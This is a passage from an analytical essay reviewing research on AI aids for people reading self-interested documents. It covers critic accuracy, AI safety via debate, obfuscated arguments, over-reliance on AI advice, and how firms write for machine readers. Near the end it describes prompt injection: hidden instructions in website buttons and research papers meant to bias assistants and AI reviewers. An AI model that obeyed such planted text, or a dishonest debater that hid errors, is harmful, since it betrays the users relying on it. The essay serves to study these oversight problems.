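The table gives some reason for caution, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the worst of the eight at answering, had the second-highest agreement. This may be because nearly all the agreed verdicts were of the same kind, as the published F1 scores imply. In that case, agreement of 95 per cent doesn't mean a miss rate of 5 per cent. If the critics nearly always alleged an error, the figures show how often the alleged errors were real, but not how many errors the critics missed. If they nearly always approved the answer, a critic that approved everything would have done just as well.

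Using a model as the reference also means the test misses errors that both the model and the critic overlook. If GPT-5.4 overlooks the same error as the critic, the two agree and the critic is scored as correct. For the same reason, the test can't measure how critics perform on problems beyond GPT-5.4's ability, where people would need them most.

In another analysis, Marro and colleagues looked for errors that critics had missed. They took pairs of answers to the same question that had both survived criticism and used GPT-5.4 to check whether the answers contradicted each other, in which case at least one must be wrong. It found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or about 4 per cent. The rate was at most 0.4 per cent among the four strongest models, but 14 to 18 per cent for pairs that included GPT-3.5. These rates are only a lower limit on missed errors, since two answers that are wrong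 in the same way don't contradict each other.

A critic can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research on AI-assisted judging measures only whether people correctly accept or reject an answer, not whether they found its real flaw. A judge who rejects a wrong proof because of an imaginary error may well reject a sound one next time. Recchia and colleagues assembled five sets of problems, in fields including medicine and coding, in which experts had marked the errors. On some of these sets, the experts beat the best models of early 2025.

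### Debate as a check on the critic

If the listener can't tell whether a criticism is sound, she could use a second critic to look for flaws in the first one's work. That critic's objections may in turn be too hard for her to judge, which calls for a third. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to turn this endless chain into a contest between two AIs:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each gives an answer.
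2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things.
4. One debater wins and the other loses, so each benefits from exposing the other's mistakes.

In one example of debate between AIs, a judge asks where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that her passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear every fact about both places, because good debaters will go straight to the points that decide the matter.

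Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems. After training, the system could answer without debating, having learned that false answers lose debates. A listener could also read a debate about a particular document, perhaps between aids from two rival providers. Both uses depend on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

### How a weak judge could settle hard questions

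To show what debate might achieve, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H that answers yes or no. Its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. They then asked which questions H could settle with different kinds of help.

- Alone, H can settle the questions that a fast algorithm can answer, a class called P.
- With one adviser who supplies evidence x, it can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) says yes". These make up the class NP, in which solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check.
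- If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) says yes". The adviser now needs evidence that survives every possible reply.
- Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every question in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

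Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a judge who listens to a debate can in theory settle much harder questions than one who checks a single adviser's evidence.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose one debater says there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are actually 78,498. It must then state how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. The opponent says which, the first debater splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. A listener could settle a dispute over a total in a company's accounts in much the same way, by looking at one entry. This technique comes from the theory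 of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a weak checker can verify a strong prover's claims.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues stress that the theorem is only an analogy for debates with human judges. They ran one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59 to 89 per cent when two debaters chose the pixels.

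The debaters in that experiment could not lie about a pixel's colour. Irving and colleagues note that debate fails if the evidence can be false, since two debaters can't usefully argue over a coin toss that nobody reveals. Quotations from a document avoid this problem because the listener can look them up. But if both debaters work only from the device firm's report, neither can quote a trial that the report leaves out.

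### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know which half contains the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests with human debaters and judges. When the honest debater lacked this kind of knowledge, a dishonest one could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

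Suppose a dishonest debater makes an argument with 100 steps, and an honest opponent thinks each step is 99 per cent likely to be right. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 37 per cent, so the opponent rightly doubts the conclusion. But it must pick one step to attack, and any step it picks is almost certainly sound. The judge checks that step, finds nothing wrong and sides with the dishonest debater. Letting the opponent win by saying "there must be a mistake somewhere" would not help, because it could then defeat any long argument, including sound ones.

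One proposed answer is to limit debate to questions that an honest debater can fully work out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers claims that can be settled by a procedure the debaters can carry out, even if it is far too long for a person to follow. One debater goes through the procedure step by step. The other can dispute any step, and the judge examines only that step. An honest opponent can always find the error because it can carry out the same procedure. The paper proves that the honest side has the advantage even if its computing power is limited and the dishonest side has much more. The method covers a claim about the overall findings of a 300-page report, but not a forecast that depends on judgement nobody can break into steps.

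The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 for cases in which nobody can find the flawed step, and AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has published a summary. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then challenges an estimate as too high or too low, and the next round is about that challenge. In the example with 100 steps, the estimator could say 99 per cent for every step and still maintain that the conclusion is probably false.

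The drawback is that some true claims become impossible to defend. The prover needs an argument whose conclusion holds even if the probabilities are slightly off, and many long chains of reasoning don't meet this requirement. A listener might therefore be protected from obfuscation but get no answer to a question that the AI could have answered correctly.

### Debates with human judges

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer, which may be true or false, and the judge can ask it questions. Consultancy resembles listening to a persuasive sender without an aid.

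*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 human judgements. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. In one case, judges had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Each judge chose one of two statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

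| What judges did between the two choices | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain in the first row is statistically significant. Consultancy brought no gain, and Carro and colleagues also found that it made judges more confident without making them more accurate.

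The advantage of debate is less certain than the first row suggests. The group in that row started well below chance, so it had more room to improve, and even choosing again at random would have brought it to about 50 per cent. The percentages imply about 92 judges in that group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with groups of this size, a gap of nine points in final accuracy would arise by chance roughly one time in four. But every group that read a debate improved, so a real benefit is likely. It seems modest, since four in ten judges still ended up with the wrong answer.

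Combining judgements helped more than discussing them. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups were right 65 per cent of the time after the debates, up from 46 per cent before. Discussing the debate afterwards changed almost nothing. Confidence was also informative. Of the judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate, 75 per cent were right, though only about a quarter of judges were that confident.

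*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that even when a debate produces the right verdict, the debaters can still influence what else the judge comes to believe by choosing which true things to say and how to present them.

### Debates with weaker AI judges

AI developers want to use models as judges, because training an AI through debate takes far more judgements than people can supply. Carro and colleagues found mixed results when they replaced the human judges with models weaker than the debaters. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

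The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks. This fits several earlier experiments, in which debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text the judge had not seen, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when the judge had the same information. Debate is therefore more likely to help someone who has not read a contract than someone who has, as long as she can trust the quotations.

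Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replaced debate with cooperation. They took difficult exam questions on which two AIs disagreed and one was right. Each AI looked for the specific point behind the disagreement and could adopt the other's answer instead of defending its own to the end. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 49.2 per cent after a standard debate, which is about the same as guessing between the two answers.

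This method assumes that both AIs are trying to find the truth. When they agree, the judge nearly always accepts their answer, so a mistake they share goes unchallenged. Jiang and colleagues say that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both their method and debate. Their method could therefore improve the advice of two loyal aids, but it does not protect the listener if one of them serves the sender.

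Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a weak AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic was free to agree or disagree with the solution. The judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. They compared this with a version without a critic, in which the first model argued for its solution. They tested five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model played both debaters and the weaker one judged.

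The critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the improvement came mainly from a fall of 7 to 10 percentage points in the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted. They rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit. This suggests that one independent critique may help a listener about as much as a full debate, with fewer rounds to run and read. But the critics in this experiment were free to say what they believed, so it didn't test whether later rounds expose a critic that lies, which is their purpose in Irving and colleagues' scheme.

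In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and adding the critic made the judge check the solution much less often. These judges tended to summarise the critic's objections as evidence without testing whether they were true. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the more successful pairs also had more capable models.

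## How people use what the aid tells them

A critique or fact-check protects people only if someone acts on it correctly. The listener may not use the aid, may believe it when it is wrong, or may ignore it when it is right. Reducing one of these failures can make another worse. For example, a warning that makes listeners more suspicious of the aid leads them to reject some of its mistakes, but also some of its correct findings.

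### Quick answers and wrong ones

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims' writers had designed them to fool readers. One group saw only the claims and was right 59 per cent of the time. A second group also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. It was right 73 per cent of the time and took two and a half minutes per claim. A third group saw the claims with a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages. It was right 74 per cent of the time and took one minute per claim.

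The averages hide what happened on the 22 per cent of claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanations were not very good at telling its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. They accepted 87 per cent of the correct verdicts and 65 per cent of the wrong ones. They would have done slightly better by always agreeing with ChatGPT, which was right on 78 per cent of claims. Those who rejected a correct explanation often relied on memory or guesswork. One remembered a tour of Alcatraz that seemed to confirm a false claim about the prison.

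People were 8 percentage points more accurate with the explanation than with the passages when the explanation was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those differences held for other aids, an explanation would help more than the passages only if the aid was right more than about 70 per cent of the time. Current models would easily exceed that on claims like these, though perhaps not on claims that a sender had chosen because aids get them wrong.

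Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". In their experiments with reasoning puzzles, people accepted 93 per cent of the AI's correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people still follow it when it is wrong. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports an experiment in which 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, discussed each one with a chatbot and rated it again. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 and could search the web. Trust in true headlines rose and trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to the user's. But people also changed their ratings when the chatbot was wrong or reached no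 conclusion.

An earlier trial by DeVerna and colleagues, with 2,159 Americans and the older ChatGPT 3.5, found no general improvement in people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The chatbot's errors may explain this. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), it recognised 90 per cent of the false headlines, but was unsure about 65 per cent of the true ones and called another 20 per cent false.

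### Advice that is wrong every time

A cautious listener can protect herself by withholding judgement. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to do so. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The AI model almost always got these questions wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, participants declined 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time when they could consult it.

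In another of the experiments, people without AI were right 28 per cent of the time and had an average confidence of 30 out of 100, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People with AI were right 10 per cent of the time and had an average confidence of 76. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer and deducted ten cents for each wrong one, people with AI consulted it a little less and were right 17 per cent of the time, still only half the rate of people with the same incentive and no AI.

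Following the AI may have been reasonable. People may have known that such tools are usually right, and the researchers had picked questions that this one got wrong. Several stronger models answered most of the questions correctly. A sensible listener would still want to learn when not to trust an aid.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people do learn this. Students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been unsure about.

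In the first experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The assistant that had always been right persuaded students in 95 per cent of the final arguments, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them in 61 per cent. By chance, students would have switched about 40 per cent of the time. Many students followed the second assistant's advice even though they rated it as often wrong.

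When people had feedback on the correct answers, they sided with a helpful assistant 67 per cent of the time and an unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, and the assistant's record made no significant difference. The assistants were instructed to persuade, which ordinary aids are not, though an aid that serves someone else's interests might be.

### More confident but not more able

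An aid can also change how able the listener believes she is. In *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, Croom (2025) gave 264 accounting students two companies' earnings announcements and five questions about each. Some students could question a chatbot called FinGPT. Others saw the same questions and FinGPT's answers as plain text, and a third group had no AI. All the students then took a ten-question quiz on the companies and rated, from 1 to 11, how well they could analyse another company without help.

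| | Quiz score out of 10 | Rating of own ability |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| AI answers as plain text | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| AI answers in a chat | 6.1 | 6.7 |

Both versions helped students learn about the companies, but those who chatted learned less than those who read the same content as text, and thought more highly of their own ability. Croom's explanation is that people who direct a conversation lose track of which abilities are theirs and which are the tool's. In a further experiment, chatting raised people's opinion of their ability when the task was complex, and that higher opinion made them more willing to invest.

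The rise in self-assessment is only about half a point on an 11-point scale, and the participants were students. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about judging aids by how people feel after using them. The readers who tried TermSight on terms of service also preferred it without scoring any better.

### Good advice that people leave unused

Many people don't use an AI aid at all, so they aren't at risk of trusting one too much. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 private investors and found that slightly more than half did not use generative AI, though that share has probably fallen since.

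People who have an aid may still give it too little weight. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist decided whether to approve real applications from past borrowers, and earned ten cents for every decision that matched what the borrower later did. An AI model trained on repayment records estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time.

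The specialists were right 68 per cent of the time without the AI and 70 per cent of the time with its exact estimate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would have been right 82 per cent of the time if they had always followed the estimate. The AI had already used everything in the application, so the specialists' own reading added nothing, and overruling the AI lowered their accuracy on average.

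When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered people a choice of aids at the end, 35 of the 149 chose to have none. Those 35 were older on average, and 40 per cent of them had never used any AI. Some had done best without an aid, perhaps because they disregarded the aid when they had one.

The contrast with fact-checking probably has to do with expertise. The crowdworkers often knew nothing about the subject and said they simply trusted ChatGPT. The loan specialists had their own methods, and the less experienced among them gained more from the AI. If this pattern is general, the people who most need an aid are also the least likely to resist its mistakes.

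Unsophisticated users may also gain less from an aid. LeCompte, in *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, describes a test of AI summaries of companies' earnings calls, each matched to the reader's level of knowledge. The summaries improved forecasts of the next year's earnings by 18 per cent for sophisticated readers and 7 per cent for unsophisticated ones, compared with reading the raw transcripts.

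### Committing to a view first

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people give their own answer before they see the AI's. This is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool so that its users have to think. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did.

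Newer results suggest that committing to an answer early is weak protection against an AI that argues. All of Jones and colleagues' students gave an answer and a confidence rating before the conversations began. The first four conversations covered questions on which their average confidence was 91 per cent. When the assistant argued against a correct answer in the first conversation, it still changed the student's mind 61 per cent of the time. Dreyfuss and Hoong sometimes asked the loan specialists for an estimate before showing them the second piece of information, and this made no systematic difference to their decisions. But those specialists were underusing the AI, so there was little over-reliance for an early estimate to reduce.

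The method also works only if the listener can form a view. Someone who has not read a 300-page report can commit only to the impression she got from the sender's summary.

### Showing the source

Another remedy is to put the source passage beside each of the aid's claims. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims, with two source documents that they could open on the same screen. People overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. Having the documents on the same screen probably matters, because in earlier work that Warren and colleagues cite, where the sources were links to other websites, people opened any of them only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

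But people used the documents less when they also had a written explanation. Those who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. So the people most likely to believe a wrong verdict also seem the least likely to check it.

Si and colleagues found that, on claims ChatGPT got wrong, people were accurate 35 per cent of the time with its explanation alone and 43 per cent with the passages added, a difference that could be due to chance. People with only the passages reached 54 per cent. Reading both took 2.7 minutes per claim, which eliminated the time saved by using the explanation alone.

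Showing people arguments for both sides, a short form of debate, corrected more of ChatGPT's errors than showing them its single explanation. But people had to choose between two cases that could both sound convincing, and they were right less often on the claims that the single explanation got right. Overall, they did no better with the two arguments than with the Wikipedia passages.

### Saying less

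Dreyfuss and Hoong's remedy is to replace the exact probability with a coarse category, such as "above 50". This removes information, so it could never help a rational listener, but it can help someone who gives the AI the wrong weight.

Suppose a loan officer approves loans that have more than a 50 per cent chance of repayment. She puts one application at 30 per cent, and the AI puts it at 60. She should approve it, because the AI's estimate already takes into account everything she has seen, but she averages the two figures, gets 45 and refuses. Now suppose the AI reports only that its estimate is above 50, and she knows that such estimates average 80. Averaging 30 and 80 gives 55, so she approves. The vaguer report offsets her distrust of the AI because it groups borderline cases with clear ones.

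Coarsening the AI's estimate can lead to worse decisions when the AI is very sure. If her own estimate is 10 per cent and the AI's is 95, seeing the exact figure would raise her estimate to 52.5 and she would approve, but hearing only "above 50" would raise it to 45 and she would refuse. Coarsening therefore helps overall only if the gains on borderline cases outweigh these losses.

Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best dividing line is usually close to the point where someone with only the AI's estimate would change her decision. In their experiment that point was 50, because both kinds of mistake were equally bad. They also tested two other lines for comparison.

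| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The exact estimate | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70 | 67% |

The right line closed about a third of the gap between the specialists with the exact estimate and the AI alone, and it made the specialists' decisions about 7 per cent faster. The wrong lines brought no gain. An aid that shows all its users the same traffic light will give some of them the wrong line, because listeners with more to lose need a warning at a lower chance of harm.

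The benefit may also depend on the setting. Dreyfuss and Hoong note that Agarwal and colleagues found no advantage for coarse categories over exact probabilities when online participants checked facts. Where coarse categories work by bringing people closer to the AI's recommendation, they help only if the recommendation is good.

### A limited listener facing the aid

The persuasion bound holds again only if the listener trusts the aid exactly as much as it deserves. In Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback, people believed a bad assistant about as readily as a good one. Being more rational would not have fully solved their problem, because someone who never learns the right answers and can't work them out herself is a limited listener to the aid too, and can judge it only by her general opinion of such tools.

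A user learns little about an aid from experience when its mistakes rarely come to light. In the earlier contract example, 4.3 per cent of the contracts passed as clean were harmful when the aid's miss rate was 10 per cent, and 21.3 per cent when it was 60 per cent. If she signed ten contracts that one of these aids had passed, and later discovered every harmful term in them, she would have a 64 per cent chance of finding none with the better aid and a 9 per cent chance with the worse one. She could then learn a good deal about her aid from the results.

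But a harmful term often has no effect until a dispute arises. If only one harmful contract in ten causes visible trouble, her chances of seeing no trouble are 96 per cent with one aid and 81 per cent with the other. She could sign contracts for years and see almost no difference between the two aids, though anyone who collected outcomes from thousands of users could easily tell them apart.

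## How senders adapt to machine readers

An aid's miss rate depends on the documents it reads, which senders write. A firm with a harmful clause gains little by finding out what an aid overlooks if one customer in a thousand uses it, but has good reason to find out if half do. Companies that sell shares to large investors probably have good reason already. The Center for Audit Quality's *How Investors are Using AI in the Decision-Making Process* (2026) reports that a majority of investors now use AI in their work.

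### Writing for the machine

The best evidence comes from company filings, because the US regulator kept a log of who downloaded them. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied about 325,000 annual and quarterly reports from 2004 to 2016. They attributed downloads to a machine if one internet address fetched the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. By this measure, machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39 to 78 per cent. Half of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds known for trading on data and algorithms.

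Companies that expected more machine readers made their filings easier for machines to process, for example by formatting tables so that a program could recognise them. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of up to 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability, while downloads by people made no difference.

This change in format is harmless or even welcome, but the same companies also changed their wording. For years, programs had measured a report's tone by counting negative words from a general psychological dictionary developed at Harvard. Almost three-quarters of those words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a word list made for financial documents, and it became the leading list for algorithms.

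Cao and colleagues found that until the list appeared in 2011, companies with many machine readers and companies with few showed similar trends in their use of the listed words. Afterwards, those with many machine readers cut back more. Each additional standard deviation of expected machine downloads was associated with about 0.1 fewer listed words per hundred, compared with an average of 1.6. The use of words on the Harvard list did not fall in the same way, which suggests that managers replaced listed words with synonyms. If they had had less bad news to report, both kinds of word should have become rarer.

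The effect is small, about 50 fewer negative words out of roughly 800 in a 50,000-word report. It doesn't prove that anyone was misled, because investors who know that companies do this can allow for it. But it shows that companies responded to a published rule for machine reading, and that those about to raise money responded more.

Senders kept adapting as machine readers became more sophisticated. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that takes account of whole sentences instead of counting words. Tone as measured by BERT then became less negative at companies with more AI-equipped investors, relative to other companies. Managers also seem to have adapted their voices. Cao and colleagues ran software on recordings of more than 43,000 conference calls and found that managers sounded more positive and excited when their companies had more machine readers. The chief executive of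 Man Group, an investment firm, took coaching to avoid words and phrases that algorithms might pick up.

There is less evidence on how companies write for today's language models. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT and Gemini scored 80 management discussions from 20 large US firms for signs of writing aimed at machines. The scores rose between 2021 and 2024. But the signs included structured formatting and an impersonal tone, so a firm might also score higher just because it used AI to draft its report.

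Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports, without naming any, that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down awkward information. It also describes a University of Chicago class in which Bradford Levy's students try to get a more favourable reading from a model. They may reorder a filing's sections and paragraphs but not rewrite it. This can work because some models are less likely to use information from the middle of a document. Padding might also work, since Liu and Liu found that irrelevant text can stop a risk from influencing a model's advice, though they did not study companies that add such text on purpose.

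*Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (Du and Tang, 2025) cites early evidence from Engel that links how companies label their figures to how many of their investors use AI. Du and Tang also asked six AI models 432 questions about figures in filings. The models answered 47 per cent correctly when a keyword search supplied passages from the ordinary web version, and 99.5 per cent when they received exactly the right text. A sender can therefore defeat an aid by making a figure hard to find, even if the aid would have understood the figure once it had the right text.

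### When cheaper reading leads to more disclosure

Machine readers can also make companies more open. The US regulator phased in a rule requiring companies to attach machine-readable labels to the figures in their reports, and from mid-2010 the largest had to label every number in the footnotes. The rule didn't require them to disclose anything new, but Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that they increased the amount of numbers in their footnotes relative to similar companies that the rule did not yet cover. An early draft, *The Impact of Investor Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (2012), puts the increase at about 135 numbers per report, or 7 per cent.

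Blankespoor draws on the unravelling argument to explain the increase. Investors who can't process the footnotes don't notice what is missing, so they don't penalise a company for leaving it out. Labels make it easy to compare a company with its peers, so investors are more likely to notice gaps and penalise them. As this explanation predicts, the increase was larger at companies with complicated businesses and smaller at those whose investors were already sophisticated.

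An unreliable aid may lead senders to disclose less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* examines companies' forecasts of their own results around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the launch, companies followed by analysts with technical backgrounds cut back their forecasting by 19.8 per cent relative to other companies. The paper's explanation is that early versions of ChatGPT sometimes invented forecasts for companies that had issued none, which hid those companies' silence and made investors trust real forecasts less. Companies therefore gained less by issuing them. The paper also found that prices reflected information faster but no more fully. It can't rule out other reasons for the cutback, and an aid that reads the actual filings should invent less than ChatGPT did in 2022.

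How senders adapt probably also depends on what the aid can verify. Cao, Liang and Moon's *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions* argues that machine readers may leave managers less discretion in financial statements, which are easier to verify than tone. If so, an accurate aid will make senders more candid about things it can check and lead them to put more of their effort into things it can't.

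### Testing drafts against the aid

A sender with a copy of the listener can test how she will react to a message instead of guessing. *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation* (Harris, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to a sender who is unsure what will convince the listener. Before choosing how to communicate, he can query a simulation of her a limited number of times. In each query, he describes a possible communication policy and message, and learns whether the simulated listener would then act as he wants. In practice, the simulation might be a focus group, an experiment on a few users or a machine learning model.

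Suppose, for example, that 30 per cent of a seller's products are good. Half of his customers need to be at least 50 per cent sure that a product is good before they buy it, and the other half need to be at least 75 per cent sure. If he can't tell them apart, he does best to satisfy the cautious ones. He recommends every good product and one in seven of the bad ones, and sells 40 per cent of the time. But he can find out which kind of customer he faces by asking a simulation a single question. He can then recommend three in seven of the bad products to the less cautious customers, who buy 60 per cent of the time, and his average rises to 50 per cent.

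This leaves the less cautious customers worse off. Three-quarters of what they bought used to be good, and now only half is, which is the least they will accept. They had benefited because the seller didn't know their standards. With K questions, he can sort customers into up to 2ᴷ groups.

The persuasion bound still holds in this model, because the listener is rational and sees the seller's final policy. But a public aid similarly lets firms simulate listeners who are not rational and do not see the policy. If customers sign whatever the aid passes, a firm can run a draft contract through the aid to learn whether they will sign it. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that companies already test draft disclosures on algorithms. The customer sees the draft that passed but does not know about the ones that failed, just as the reader did not know that a firm had run forty trials and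 written up twenty.

The aid in the earlier example misses 10 per cent of harmful contracts and flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. When 30 per cent of contracts are harmful, a clean report from this aid leaves a 4.3 per cent risk. That risk rises if firms word 80 per cent of the harmful contracts so that the aid always misses them. Out of a thousand contracts, 300 are harmful, and 240 of those get through because of their wording. The aid also misses 6 of the other 60 and correctly passes 665 of the 700 harmless ones. It therefore passes 911 contracts, of which 246 are harmful, so a clean report leaves a risk of about 27 per cent, only slightly below the 30 per cent risk the listener faced before she used the aid.

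The aid hasn't changed, so a test on the old contracts would still give a miss rate of 10 per cent. A listener who relies on that test will trust a clean report as much as before. Much less adaptation can change what she should do. If she loses ten times as much from a harmful contract as she gains from a harmless one, she should stop signing the contracts that the aid passes once firms have reworded about 14 per cent of harmful contracts in this way.

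Firms might get harmful contracts past the aid without knowing how it works. Suppose each new wording of a harmful contract has an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, and every firm with such a contract keeps rewording it until a version passes or the firm reaches its limit on attempts.

| Wordings a firm can try | Harmful contracts that pass | Risk after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.3% |
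| 3 | 27% | 10.9% |
| 7 | 52% | 19.1% |
| 15 | 79% | 26.4% |
| 30 | 96% | 30.2% |

In the last row, contracts that the aid passes are slightly riskier than the average contract, because the aid still flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones, whose drafters didn't test them, but only 4 per cent of the harmful ones. Trial and error could work less well than the table shows, since the aid's verdicts on different wordings of a real clause would not be independent and some terms may be too blatant to disguise. But a firm could also learn from each failure or have a language model write the variants.

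### Hidden instructions

A sender can reword a document to exploit what the aid misses. The sender can also put instructions to the aid in the document. A language model receives the user's request and the document as text, so it may follow those instructions as though the user had given them.

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions behind website buttons that offer an AI summary of a page. In 60 days of email traffic, its security researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. The prompts were meant to make the user's assistant favour the company in later conversations, and the most aggressive ones included whole passages of advertising. All came from real businesses, not hackers, and one of those businesses sold security products.

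Microsoft gives no figures for how often these attempts worked, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. But a successful attempt can do more damage than a reworded contract, which deceives the aid about only one document. A planted preference can bias the aid's advice on other subjects weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button and has no reason to suspect anything. The aid then no longer works only towards her goals, which is one of the conditions for a loyal aid.

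In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to write favourable reviews. If an AI reviewer followed them, the editor would receive the review the authors wanted instead of an independent assessment.

### Defences

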